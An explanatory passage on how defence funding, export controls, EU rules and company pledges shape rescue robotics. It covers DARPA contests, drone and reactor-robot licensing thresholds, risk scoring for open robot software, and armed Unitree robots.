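Pentagon money helped to create the rescue robot company SCHAFT. Under Google's ownership, SCHAFT turned down further DARPA funding, and DARPA used the money to support other teams, according to IEEE Spectrum's *SCHAFT Staying in DARPA Robotics Challenge, More Teams Joining DRC Finals*. SCHAFT did not compete in the final, and Google's parent company closed it in 2018 (*Google shuts down bipedal robot team Schaft*, 2018).

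The university's researchers could enter a Pentagon contest if someone else paid. Another team from the same laboratory competed in the 2015 final with backing from NEDO, a civilian Japanese agency, and came 11th. (The winner was KAIST, a South Korean university that robotics researchers later threatened to boycott over a weapons laboratory.) The civilian funding kept the team's budget independent of the military, but DARPA could still see how well its robot worked.

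Japan then set up ImPACT, a civilian-funded programme modelled on DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Cabinet Office started it in 2014 with a fund of 55 billion yen for high-risk research in many fields. ImPACT's Tough Robotics Challenge, led by Satoshi Tadokoro of Tohoku University, developed snake-like robots, legged robots, drones and sensor suits for rescue dogs until the programme ended in early 2019.

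Japanese universities have faced growing pressure to reconsider their distance from the military. The defence ministry began funding outside research in 2015, and in 2017 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, reaffirmed its old opposition to military research. In June 2025 parliament passed a law that turns the council from a state body into a corporation from October 2026. Critics fear this will make it less independent. The law doesn't require any university to accept defence money, so a researcher in Urata and Nakanishi's position could still face the same choice.

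### Europe's civilian-only rule

By contrast, one military institution in Europe used civilian money for rescue research. Belgium's Royal Military Academy led ICARUS, an EU project that began in 2012 with a budget of about €17.5 million and developed ground, air and sea robots for search and rescue teams. When floods hit Bosnia in 2014, the academy sent a drone with a Belgian relief team to map the damage and help work out where the water might have moved old landmines, a task for which an army's knowledge of mines was very useful.

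Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires the work it funds to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The rule restricts what a project is for, not who takes part, so a military academy can still lead one. It also can't control every later use of the research. For example, if a Horizon project publishes a paper on better software for crossing rubble, a weapons company can read it.

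In July 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the rule in the programme for 2028 to 2034, so that the programme could also support dual-use research. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a final text before the change can take effect. One project could then develop navigation for both fire services and armies, which could save money and might help the two share what they learn about failures. Researchers who want nothing to do with the military would be less comfortable with EU grants, and they could no longer assume that their partners had only civilian aims.

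The EU pays for military research through a separate programme, the European Defence Fund. The fund cannot support lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and attacking people. It could pay for a stretcher robot with a gun if a soldier chose every target. It could also pay for a weapon that automatically shoots down drones, because the exclusion applies only to attacks on people.

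The American directive on autonomous weapons has no such exclusion. The European rule is firmer, but it covers only the fund's own money, so a member state can still pay for the same weapon from its national budget.

### Where did the technology end up?

The best-documented transfers from defence research are to civilian use, as with the PackBot and driverless cars. DARPA held its earlier contests for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007 with the aim of protecting supply convoys from roadside bombs. In 2004, no vehicle got further than 7.3 miles along the 150-mile route, but Pratt writes that by 2013 car companies were using the results of the contests to build cars that help drivers or drive themselves.

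It is much harder to trace what came out of the rescue contests:

| Result | What happened next | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| SCHAFT's robot | Google bought the company, and its parent closed it | Good, but no sign of any rescue or military use |
| Gazebo | It remained free for anyone to download | Good on availability, weak on who used it for what |
| Atlas | Boston Dynamics kept developing legged robots | Good, but DARPA's contest was only one influence |
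| DART's triage system | Battelle, which makes it, names military, humanitarian and disaster uses | A statement of intent |

Spot's history is hard to untangle. The company that built Atlas for DARPA now sells Spot commercially, and the winners of DARPA's triage contest used three of them. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security tested a robot based on Spot with first responders in El Paso (Newsroom America, 2026, *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach*). That robot has an arm and can carry environmental sensors, and its intended users include bomb technicians. The Pentagon's long support for Spot's manufacturer surely helped Spot's development, but it would be misleading to call Spot a product of the rescue contests.

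Evidence that work from the contests reached weapons is weaker still. In 2026, the US Army held a competition to explore military uses for humanoid robots (Terrill, 2026, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*). The Robotics Challenge had made humanoids look more practical, so a connection is plausible but unproven. Armies rarely publish where their robots' code came from, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nothing was reused.

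### Does defence money steer rescue research?

DARPA chooses the tasks and the scoring, so it has some influence over what the teams build. It may also pull rescue research towards things that soldiers need and rescuers don't, but many of its requirements can't show whether it does, because both groups want them. For example, Pratt's slides list abilities that the Pentagon still had to develop after the first physical contest, including working with intermittent communications and without much advance knowledge of the place, and a rescue robot needs both of these in a collapsed building.

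Autonomy is a better test. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, a team had to pass the four technical tests of the 2026 final with fully autonomous robots before it could compete for the main prize. In the main event, where robots worked with medics, a team got 15 bonus points if its robots were autonomous at least 60% of the time. Murphy found that responders at Surfside wanted live pictures, not full autonomy. A rescue team writing those rules might have given the bonus for something else, such as setting up quickly.

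There is a good civilian argument for the bonus, though, because when 54 people are hurt and only a few medics are available, nobody has time to drive six robots. The rest of the scoring is also hard to call military. Half of the marks in the main event were for finding casualties and sorting them quickly and accurately, and half were for treating and evacuating them. In the search test, teams lost points for reporting casualties who weren't there. NIST's maze test has no such penalty, and adding one would help rescuers.

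The training data may have a subtler influence. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), an Army surgical research institute produced the data, DARPA and the Army own it jointly, and teams may not share or reuse it. Self-funded teams were not allowed to collect any other data on human subjects for the contest, because DARPA couldn't supervise their research ethics. This is a sensible way to protect volunteers, but it means that the Army's choice of injuries, people and camera angles shapes what every team's software learns. For example, a team that wanted its robot to recognise hypothermia in an elderly flood victim would depend on the Army's data including similar cases.

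DARPA can also redirect research by leaving a field. Pratt told Thielman that its programme managers stay for only two to five years and that new topics come up every year or two. The In the Moment programme's move from triage to cybersecurity is one example of how quickly priorities can change. A university group that has built its laboratory around casualty detection may have to follow the next contest, whatever it is about, which seems a more realistic worry than secret weapons work.

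DARPA also has little need to use rescue as a cover for weapons, because it funds military robots openly. Its RACER programme, launched in 2021, developed software for driving off-road without GPS, and DARPA has since handed it to the Army and Marines, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. In another experiment, four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*).

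### Would anyone else have paid?

A more favourable reading is that DARPA pays for public goods that civilian agencies would not fund. Gazebo is the strongest example. DARPA asked the foundation to make the simulator useful to the whole field, and paid for features that the contest didn't need, such as easier ways to model buildings. In its 2012 call, DARPA hoped that the simulator would lower the cost of entering the robotics market and even help school students design robots. A fire service could hardly have justified spending $6 million on that.

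Civilian organisations also pay for rescue research. Homeland Security funded most of NIST's robot tests, the EU paid for much of ICARUS, and Japan's Cabinet Office paid for the Tough Robotics Challenge. Some funding is private. In September 2026, XPRIZE (2026), a foundation that runs prize contests, named the winners of an $11 million competition to detect and fight wildfires, including with autonomous systems. The prize money was almost three times that of DARPA's triage finals, although DARPA also paid some of its teams directly.

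So DARPA is not the only possible sponsor, though it may still be unusually willing to pay for work that is likely to fail. Only a few of the 24 robots that came to the final of its Robotics Challenge completed the course upright, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, and videos of robots falling got much of the attention. Three teams nevertheless completed all eight tasks. This was decent progress, since Pratt had expected the robots in the earlier trials to move about as well as a one-year-old child, but most of the robots were still not fit to send into a burning building.

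The public has gained software, trained engineers and a better idea of what robots can't do, but few robots that a rescue team can afford. Pratt wrote in 2013 that the machines cost up to several million dollars each, and that governments and companies would have to bring the price down so that robots were available before the next disaster. Contest funding doesn't cover the cost for a fire service to buy a robot, maintain it for ten years and train three shifts to use it. The Fukushima robots arrived before anyone at the plant knew how to operate them, and more prize money for better robots would not have fixed that.

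## How do export controls treat rescue robots?

The robots that American companies sent to Fukushima were exports, and governments require a licence to export some robots because a foreign army could use them. The rules depend mostly on what a machine can do, so a search drone and an attack drone with the same endurance start out in the same category. Some of the features that trigger the licence requirement are ones rescuers badly need, and a few are safety features.

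### How a control list works

Groups of governments negotiate most of the control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and long-range drones. A third group covers nuclear goods, and a fourth covers chemical and biological goods. Members then write the agreed entries into their own law. The EU puts them in an annex to Regulation 2021/821 and usually updates the annex at least once a year, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

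An exporter has four things to check:

1. **The product.** Each entry sets a technical threshold, such as an hour of flight. In the code 9A012, the 9 stands for aerospace and the A for equipment (D would be software and E know-how). The next digit usually shows where the entry came from, with 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for missiles, 2 for nuclear goods and 3 for chemical and biological ones.
2. **The destination.** Listed goods need an authorisation to leave the EU, though a general one covers many sales to close partners. The American list gives reasons for each control, such as national security, and a chart shows which reasons require a licence for which country.
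3. **The buyer.** The licensing authority may want a signed statement of who will use the product and for what.
4. **The catch-all clauses.** These can require a licence for an unlisted product if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that it is for a forbidden use. One EU clause covers military use in countries under an arms embargo.

Only the buyer checks and catch-all clauses depend directly on what the buyer plans to do with the robot, and even these can be crude. For example, American rules count a foreign coast guard as a "military end user", although coast guards do a lot of rescue work.

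### A search drone with a thermal camera

Suppose a company sells a search drone that flies for 45 minutes, stays stable in gusts of 25 knots (46.3 km/h) and can fly beyond its pilot's sight. At 15 metres per second, it covers about 40 km on one battery. Its thermal camera takes 30 images a second.

The drone comes under entry 9A012. The Wassenaar version, which the EU also uses, covers drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they are designed for 25-knot gusts. Our drone is covered because it is designed for those gusts. A version built only for calm weather would not be controlled, but it would be less useful for rescue because people tend to get lost in bad weather.

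The MTCR limits don't affect this drone. They start at a range of 300 km, and the strictest apply to drones that can carry 500 kg that far. That is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and very few search teams need a drone to carry so much.

The main threshold for the camera is a frame rate of 9 hertz, or 9 images a second. Slides from the US Department of Energy list faster thermal video cameras under entry 6A003 and slower ones under 6A993. Exporters can send the slower cameras to almost every country without a licence. Many manufacturers sell the same model in both speeds. To protect the threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these American controls, also requires a licence for software that increases a camera's frame rate. Even a slow camera needs a licence if the exporter knows it is for a military end user, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody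 (2024).

The 9-hertz threshold makes some sense, because fast video matters more for aiming at a moving target than for finding someone who is lying still. If a drone searches at 10 metres per second and its camera's view is 40 metres long, a motionless hiker stays in view for four seconds. That gives 36 images at 9 hertz, which should be plenty, and 120 at 30 hertz. A car doing 54 km/h moves 1.7 metres between images at 9 hertz and half a metre at 30 hertz. But rescuers also want fast video because it makes a drone easier to fly in the dark, and a slow camera is good enough for attacking someone who is asleep.

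American treatment of the drone changed twice in 2026:

| Rule | What an exporter needs for this drone |
|---|---|
| EU list | Authorisation for any export from the EU |
| US, before 20 January 2026 | A licence, except for Australia, Canada and the UK |
| US, from 20 January | No licence for most Wassenaar members |
| US, from 13 August | No licence for most countries, unless it carries a listed thermal camera |
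| China, from 18 November | A certificate for each shipment, or strict review if it is going to the US |

According to the January rule (Federal Register, 2026), controls "have not kept pace" with the commercial market. In August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) dropped the wind test and raised the endurance threshold for national security controls to three hours. The wind test had brought many widely available commercial drones under the controls, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

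The August exception matters most to rescuers. Steptoe, another law firm, reports that the strictest national security control still applies to a drone of any endurance if it incorporates certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors. BIS worries that an adversary could buy a cheap drone just to remove its "high-performance, easily-removable payloads". The thermal camera that makes this drone useful for searches therefore also keeps it under the strictest control. With a listed camera on board, the drone seems to face a tougher rule than it did between January and August. The simplest way to avoid that rule is to fit the 9-hertz version of the camera.

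Christen and colleagues' schema also counts easily swapped payloads against a robot. Both sets of rules therefore give designers a reason to build a sealed machine with fixed equipment, which is less convenient for rescuers.

Steptoe notes that if a company adds even one feature to a drone for a military customer, and no civilian version would have that feature, the company should check whether the drone now belongs under 9A610, the stricter entry for military aircraft.

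### A robot for a damaged reactor

On a tracked robot built with a programmable arm for work inside a damaged nuclear plant, the tracks don't match any of the entries below, but several other parts might.

The robot's arm is the main problem under export controls. Entry 2B007 in the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) covers robots specially designed or rated to survive a total radiation dose above 5,000 gray. A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation, and ten at once would kill almost anyone. At 10 gray an hour, a robot would reach the threshold after 500 hours, which is a long time for a single mission but not for a machine that spends years taking a reactor apart.

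Two details of this entry are odd from a safety point of view. First, the definition of "robot" excludes arms that a person can only operate by hand or remote control, so two arms with identical shielding can be treated differently if only one is programmable. Second, the threshold depends on a robot's design or rating, so a manufacturer who tests a robot properly and publishes the result may need a licence that a less careful competitor avoids. The machines bound for Fukushima presumably had no such rating, since DARPA had to help work out whether they would survive.

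The UK government (2025) list also has an entry, 2B207, for robots specially designed to meet national safety standards for handling high explosives. The entry comes from the nuclear list, because people who shape explosives for a nuclear weapon want robots whose motors won't set them off. A certificate that a robot won't ignite gas in a collapsed building covers a different hazard and wouldn't trigger the entry, but a bomb-disposal robot with a high-explosives rating might.

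The same list covers remote arms that reach through or over the wall of a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material, if the wall is at least 0.6 metres thick. Such arms can help extract plutonium from used nuclear fuel. They would be useless in rubble, so the entry hardly affects rescue robots.

Export controls may also apply to a rescue robot's gas sensors. American entry 2B351, as given in the eCFR (the online federal rulebook), covers monitors that run continuously and can detect chemical warfare agents at very low concentrations. It doesn't cover an ordinary methane detector. These monitors are restricted even though they protect people, because a secret chemical weapons plant also needs to protect its workers from leaks.

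The most striking entry for rescue is Chinese. In Announcement No. 49, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) listed know-how for controlling unmanned ground machines in complex terrain with poor communications, which describes a collapsed building rather well. The entry, 9E904, applies only if the technology does all of the following:

- compresses images by at least 75%, keeping their meaning;
- rebuilds each image within 150 milliseconds;
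- correctly interprets at least 70% of task sequences on the robot itself;
- answers spoken or written instructions within a second;
- completes at least 95% of tasks in unknown surroundings.

The last condition makes reliability itself a reason for control. NIST's pass mark for response robots is 80%. To show 95% reliability with 95% confidence, a robot would have to complete 59 tasks in a row without a failure, but the announcement doesn't define a task or a test. A developer whose robot is 94% reliable could be free to export it, but could need a licence after fixing the remaining bugs.

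### Do the thresholds pick out weapons?

Here is how well each threshold separates harmful uses from rescue:

| Threshold | Why rescuers might want it | Does it pick out harmful use? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal video above 9 hertz | Flying at night | Partly |
| Flight of 30 minutes, 1 hour or 3 hours | Longer searches | Poorly |
| Stable in 46.3 km/h gusts | Searches in bad weather | No |
| One station controls more than 10 aircraft (China) | Covering a large area | Poorly |
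| Range of 300 km | Searches at sea | Partly |
| 500 kg carried 300 km | Rarely needed | Well |
| Spray tank above 20 litres (US) or 80 litres (China) | Possibly firefighting | Partly |
| Arm that survives 5,000 gray | Reactor accidents | Partly |
| Arm that reaches into a hot cell | Hardly ever needed | Well |
| 95% success in unknown surroundings (China) | Almost every mission | No |

For short distances, a search drone is more likely than a one-way attack drone to exceed the endurance threshold, because it has to fly back. An attack drone that flies for 25 minutes at 20 metres per second can hit a target 30 km away, and its endurance is below even the 30-minute threshold. A search drone with the same battery has to turn round after 15 km, which leaves no time to search.

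The limit on aircraft per station has the same weakness. The six drones per person in Barr and colleagues' experiment are below the Chinese threshold, and the 15 in the inspection study are above it. Adding an eleventh drone does not make the job more violent. Still, the concern has some basis, because a swarm is harder to shoot down than a single aircraft.

### Whatever is already public

Most export control lists exempt published work. Global Affairs Canada has long used the standard note that exempts software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone may pass on, even if it is copyrighted. A similar note exempts public technical information and basic scientific research, meaning work done to gain new knowledge with no particular practical goal. The Robot Operating System, the Gazebo simulator and published person detectors can therefore be exported almost anywhere, and any limit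 on sharing such code has to be voluntary.

Much rescue research isn't basic in this sense, because it aims to produce a working robot. A university may need a licence to email unpublished design files for a listed drone to a foreign partner, but it generally doesn't need one once the files are public.

The exemptions also cover most assurance tools. NIST publishes the designs for its ramps and its scoring rules, and anyone can download a model checker. These tools also aren't specific to a listed product. The lists do restrict some physical test equipment, though they are unlikely to add plywood ramps. The UK list, for example, includes very precise turntables and certain centrifuges that exceed 100 times the force of gravity, both under missile entries.

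Unpublished evidence about a particular robot is harder to classify. Exporters generally need a licence for information that is specifically responsible for reaching a listed threshold. Flight-control data that show how a drone stays stable in strong gusts could qualify, while a record of operators' mistakes probably wouldn't. China's November rules also list the sense-and-avoid technology that stops controlled drones from hitting things. A safety engineer may need a lawyer to work out which parts of a near-miss report can be sent abroad.

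Some control lists exempt medical equipment. The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) exempts equipment specially designed for medical use, even if it contains listed parts. A stretcher robot might qualify, but a search drone probably wouldn't, since it finds patients and doesn't treat them.

### Three governments move apart

The shared lists have become harder to update. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine for the difficulty of reaching agreement, and EU states agreed to some extra controls among themselves. The EU's 2025 list took effect in November 2025. A further update in 2026 mainly concerned chipmaking, advanced computing and 3D printing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Rescue robots therefore don't seem to be a priority.

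The United States loosened its drone export rules, while China loosened some controls and added others. Chinese exporters can now get a certificate by registering the shipment for drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and handle strong wind. Drones with longer endurance need a full licence. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, also reports new controls on some walking excavators, which can climb steep slopes on legs and would be useful after a landslide.

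China has also aimed controls at particular buyers. In July 2026, Announcement No. 30 from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) banned dual-use exports to 14 European organisations. Most are companies, including the arms maker Rheinmetall, but one is Wrocław University of Science and Technology in Poland. The ban also stops foreigners from passing listed Chinese goods on to these organisations, so a laboratory at the university couldn't simply buy a listed Chinese motor for a search drone through a German shop. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.* (2026) reported that in August China began strict case-by-case review of listed drones and parts going to the United States, with no simplified procedures.

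### Do the controls hold up rescues?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a licence delaying a rescue. The known delay at Fukushima came from training the operators. The best number available is an indirect one, BIS's estimate that its January rule would eliminate only 30 licence applications a year. That may mean the old rule was a minor nuisance, or that foreign fire services had already given up on American drones and bought Chinese ones.

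A rescue team that flies to an earthquake abroad is exporting its equipment, even if it brings everything home. China's new rules have a quick procedure for drones that go to a civilian trade fair and come straight back, but not for drones that go to a disaster. A Chinese team taking a search drone that can fly for four hours would need a licence. Exporters must also declare the specifications of goods that fall just short of a threshold, and customs officers can hold a shipment while they question the figures. Extending the trade-fair procedure to recognised relief teams would be an easy improvement.

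### Have cheap parts overtaken the controls?

The case against export controls is strong for small drones. BIS says that capabilities which once gave armies an advantage are now available to consumers for much less money. A short-range attack drone doesn't need a thermal camera on the control list or 30 minutes of battery life, and its builder may not care about testing it. A licence rule that covers a mountain rescue drone but not this attack drone has little benefit.

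Defenders of export controls can reply that controls only have to make weapons slower and more expensive to build, and that some parts still come from few suppliers. The Chinese company DJI has had more than two-thirds of the world drone market in recent years, according to New Vision's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026). When one country dominates supply, its export licences can have a large effect, but they also give it leverage over rescue teams that depend on its products.

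The controls look most useful for equipment that is scarce and has few civilian buyers, such as hot-cell arms and drones that carry half a tonne. For ordinary search drones, checking the buyer makes more sense than adding another endurance threshold. The August rule moves partly in this direction, since BIS freed most short-endurance drones from national security controls but kept the restrictions on military users. Buyer checks are limited too, because buyers can only state their plans at the time of sale, and a drone sold to a fire service can be carrying a grenade a year later.

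## What limits have robotics researchers and companies set themselves?

Export controls mostly exempt published research, so the main limits on open robot software are the ones its developers choose. Some robot makers have also promised not to arm their products or help anyone else do so. Companies can usually keep promises about their own conduct, but promises about what customers will do have often failed. Only a few companies have kept any real power to enforce them.

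### How open software ends up in weapons

Righetti and Boulanin, a roboticist and an arms-control researcher, want robotics to stay open but think the field has barely considered the risks. Open code saves weapon builders a lot of work. The Robot Operating System (ROS), for example, has a military version, ROS-M. Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, free software that controls small multi-rotor drones, in drones that fly into their targets and explode. The Islamic State has used shop-bought drones and open-source software for almost a decade. Righetti and Boulanin argue that developers can't count on others using their work as intended, though they don't consider all military use to be misuse.

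Open code can also give attackers a way in. Someone tried to hide a backdoor in XZ Utils, a tool distributed with the Linux operating system. Most ROS users admit that they don't invest enough in cybersecurity. A hacked rescue robot could hurt people even if no army adopted it. Large trained models are another risk, because a model that works on many kinds of robot takes less engineering to misuse.

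Robot designs spread too. Martina (2026) reports in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* that Unitree, a Chinese company, based its most successful robot dogs on research funded by the US military. A former MIT researcher told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched those of the university's Mini Cheetah almost "to the millimeter". The Royal Australian Air Force notes that the research was openly published. Chinese state television has since shown an armed Unitree robot with soldiers. Because military programmes paid for the research, this isn't a simple case of civilian research being used for weapons.

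### Scoring a search drone

Righetti and Boulanin suggest that developers follow three standard steps from risk management before they release anything:

1. **Identify and analyse the risk.** Developers ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. A tested, documented package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper.
2. **Evaluate it.** They decide whether the risk is tolerable given the benefits. They can accept it, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or pass it on by alerting colleagues or the government.
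3. **Mitigate it.** They choose measures that make misuse less likely or less harmful.

For the second step, Righetti and Boulanin give an example risk matrix that rates likelihood and severity from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplies them. A hypothetical case to rate is an open-source package that lets a cheap drone search a forest by camera, without GPS. It is well documented and takes an afternoon to install.

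The package scores 3 for likelihood of misuse. Righetti and Boulanin say it is easy to foresee attack drones using vision-based navigation, and an army whose GPS is jammed would want it badly. Severity is harder to judge. One small drone can kill a few people, which suggests a 2 and gives the package an overall score of 6 (3 × 2).

The legend puts 6 in two bands. Scores of 4 to 6 are medium and call for measures to reduce the risk, while scores of 6 to 9 are high and call for drastic action or avoiding the risk. The developers could therefore publish with precautions or shelve the package, depending on which band they use. The grid labels 6 as high. It also labels 3 as medium, although the legend lists it as low. It makes sense to follow the grid, because its labels for the six possible scores are consistent if 1 and 2 are low, 3 and 4 are medium, and 6 and 9 are high.

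Even with a corrected legend, the scores would depend heavily on judgement. Someone who imagines thousands of drones running the package would rate severity at 3, for a score of 9. The matrix also measures how likely misuse is, rather than how much this release increases that likelihood. If armies can already navigate without GPS, withholding the package mainly hurts rescuers.

### Between open and closed

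Developers have choices other than publishing everything and publishing nothing. Here are the options that Righetti and Boulanin list, applied to the search package:

| Option | What the developers could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out details | Publish the method without the settings for fast flight | Others can work out the settings |
| Differential privacy | Add statistical noise to protect people in the training data | Doesn't hinder an attack |
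| Staged release | Publish the paper first and the code later | Nobody can recall a stage once it is out |
| Controlled access | Give the code only to rescue teams that identify themselves | A team can pass it on |
| Limited functions | Cap the drone's speed | Anyone with the source code can remove the cap |
| Technical safeguards | Stop the drone from leaving a set area | Same as for the speed cap |
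| Licence or code of conduct | Forbid use in weapons | An army at war may ignore it |
| Advocacy | Ask the government for rules | Slow, and the government may want the weapon |

Controlled access looks best for the flight-ready code, with the paper left open. If controlled access lowered the likelihood from 3 to 2, the package would score 4, which is medium in both the grid and the legend. However, the export exemption covers software that anyone may pass on, so a package with controlled access might lose the exemption, and a rescue team abroad might then have to wait for a licence.

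### Why biology's rules only partly fit

Righetti and Boulanin take several of their ideas from biology, which has safeguards with no equivalent in robotics. The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen papers for dangerous material before posting them, and companies that make synthetic genes ask customers to prove who they are and say what the genes are for.

However, they don't think robotics can simply copy these rules. Governments regulate who may do some kinds of biological research and where. Few groups have the resources to make a biological weapon, but any motivated person can build a crude robotic weapon from shop-bought parts and free software. Robots also combine physical movement with autonomous decisions, which changes the balance between the benefits and risks of openness.

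Misuse is more likely in robotics, which strengthens the case for controls, but so much is already available that screening new papers would achieve less. A website also can't control copies of code it has already released, whereas a gene company can refuse to ship an order.

Righetti and Boulanin therefore propose a roadmap for robotics with four parts:

- **Education.** Teachers would cover misuse and cybersecurity in core robotics courses, for example when students design a robot, instead of leaving them to a separate ethics class.
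- **Incentives.** Funders could require risk assessments, and journals could treat a good one as a research contribution. Awards would be a cheap way to start.
- **Moderation.** Professional societies would sort research into risk levels, as biology does with laboratories. High-risk papers would face screening, and high-risk code would have restricted access. A committee would also record real cases of misuse.
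- **Red lines.** Researchers would agree on unacceptable uses and write them into licences, which would give developers grounds to revoke access, refuse updates, sue or blacklist.

The record of real cases may be the most valuable item for the effort it takes, because without it developers have to guess the likelihood score. Risk levels would be much harder to agree on. Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that states have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 and remain divided, and roboticists are unlikely to find agreement easy either.

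### From Clearpath's promise to a six-company pledge

Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company that makes wheeled and tracked robots for researchers, promised in August 2014 not to build "killer robots", meaning weapons that attack without a human in the loop. It said it would keep supplying armies with robots for work such as logistics and search and rescue. Only Clearpath could enforce its promise not to build killer robots, and there seems to be no public evidence that the company broke it.

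In October 2022 Clearpath joined Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics and Open Robotics in a broader pledge (Business Wire, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, 2022). The six companies promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software for them, and not to support others in doing so. Clearpath's 2014 promise allowed it to build a robot with a gun that a soldier aims remotely. The 2022 pledge rules this out if the robot counts as "advanced-mobility", but doesn't define that term.

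The letter has other gaps. The companies promised to review what customers plan to do with their robots, but only "when possible". They said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves. They also asked everyone else in robotics not to "enable" the arming of such robots, but promised only not to "support" it themselves. A company that sells a robot to someone who then bolts a rifle to it has arguably enabled the weapon without supporting it. The letter also names no inspector and sets no penalty for companies that break their promises.

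Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* says that the company still wants to work with armies and police on tasks such as search and rescue. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) acknowledges a bigger limitation: restricting the use of its software in weapons is "difficult, if not impossible". Open Robotics maintains ROS and the Gazebo simulator, whose licences let people use them for almost anything. It can still refuse to give weapon builders its staff's time and expertise.

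### Unitree's armed robots

Unitree's robots have turned up with weapons several times since the pledge. Most of these cases come from an investigation by Kharon, a research firm:

- In November 2023, US Marines tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher.
- In May 2024, Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 in an exercise with Cambodia. The robots carried assault rifles, according to Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*.
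- In April 2025, a Chinese military video showed a Go2 firing a rifile at a target.
- In July 2025, a college in Chongqing posted footage of a military training exercise with two armed Unitree robots, one of which fired a rocket across an athletics field.
- In 2026, an armed version of the AS2-W, which has wheels on its legs, appeared in joint military drills, as Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reports.

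Unitree said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made the modifications. Sun, who is very critical of the system Unitree operates in, thinks the company "isn't really lying". China's government gives successful technology firms tax breaks and other help, and encourages the universities that buy their products to do defence research. The army can then benefit without placing an order. Outsiders don't know exactly how the robots in the videos reached the soldiers.

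Unitree may have kept its promise not to arm robots itself, but it seems much less likely that it reviewed its customers carefully. In December 2022, two months after the pledge, North University of China recorded that it was buying from Unitree for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may never have seen that document, but the university is well known for weapons research. At least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence work, according to Kharon. Chinese rules from March 2025 also restrict what companies can disclose about the military, so Unitree might be unable to report misuse even if it wanted to.

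The pledge gave the other five companies no way to respond, and the penalty came from the US government instead. The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). Since 30 June, the Pentagon has generally been unable to sign contracts with listed companies, as Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) explains. This stops future purchases by the Marines but does not restrict the use of rifles on robots in China.

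### A contract with an off switch

Boston Dynamics goes further than the pledge by putting its rule into a contract. Since online sales of its robot dog Spot began in June 2020, buyers have had to agree not to arm it, according to The Star's *Dog-like robots now on sale in the US* (2020). Under the company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), as revised in December 2025, anyone who deliberately uses Spot to harm or intimidate a person, or to "enable any weapon", loses the warranty. Their software licence also ends immediately, and the company may disable the robot. The Dallas police would have broken these terms if they had used a Spot to deliver their bomb.

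Leasing gives the company even more control, because it still owns the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) lets the company inspect a robot on ten days' notice and repossess it after a serious breach. American police forces that buy or lease a Spot must also publish a policy that should cover weapons, among other issues. Such a policy would have answered one of the open questions about Dallas, whether the police had decided in advance if a robot could be used to kill.

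These are the strongest terms of any commitment here, but Boston Dynamics has to find out about the weapon before it can act, and presumably needs a connection to the robot to disable it. There seems to be no well-documented case of the company disabling a robot for this reason. The clause that lets it do so also conflicts with the White House memorandum's rule against letting companies disable military AI, so an army that relied on Spot would want the clause removed, even if it used the robot only to look for casualties.

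The lease can also restrict rescue work. The clause that bans weapons also bans taking Spot anywhere that would contaminate it with something water and mild soap can't remove. A team that sent a leased Spot into a damaged reactor could breach the contract, even though the company advertises the robot for radiological emergencies.

### Civil clauses and the KAIST boycott

Universities have also set their own limits. Besides the University of Tokyo's ban on military funding, dozens of German universities have a civil clause, which commits their research to civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986. Universities usually enforce their own clauses, and outsiders can't easily tell how strictly. Like the EU's civilian-only rule, a civil clause can't restrict who uses the published results. Bavaria banned civil clauses at its public universities in 2024.

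In February 2018 KAIST, a university whose robot had won DARPA's disaster contest three years earlier, opened a military AI centre with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company. That April, more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott, saying they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects. They wanted its president to promise that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president gave that assurance within days, and the researchers called off the boycott.

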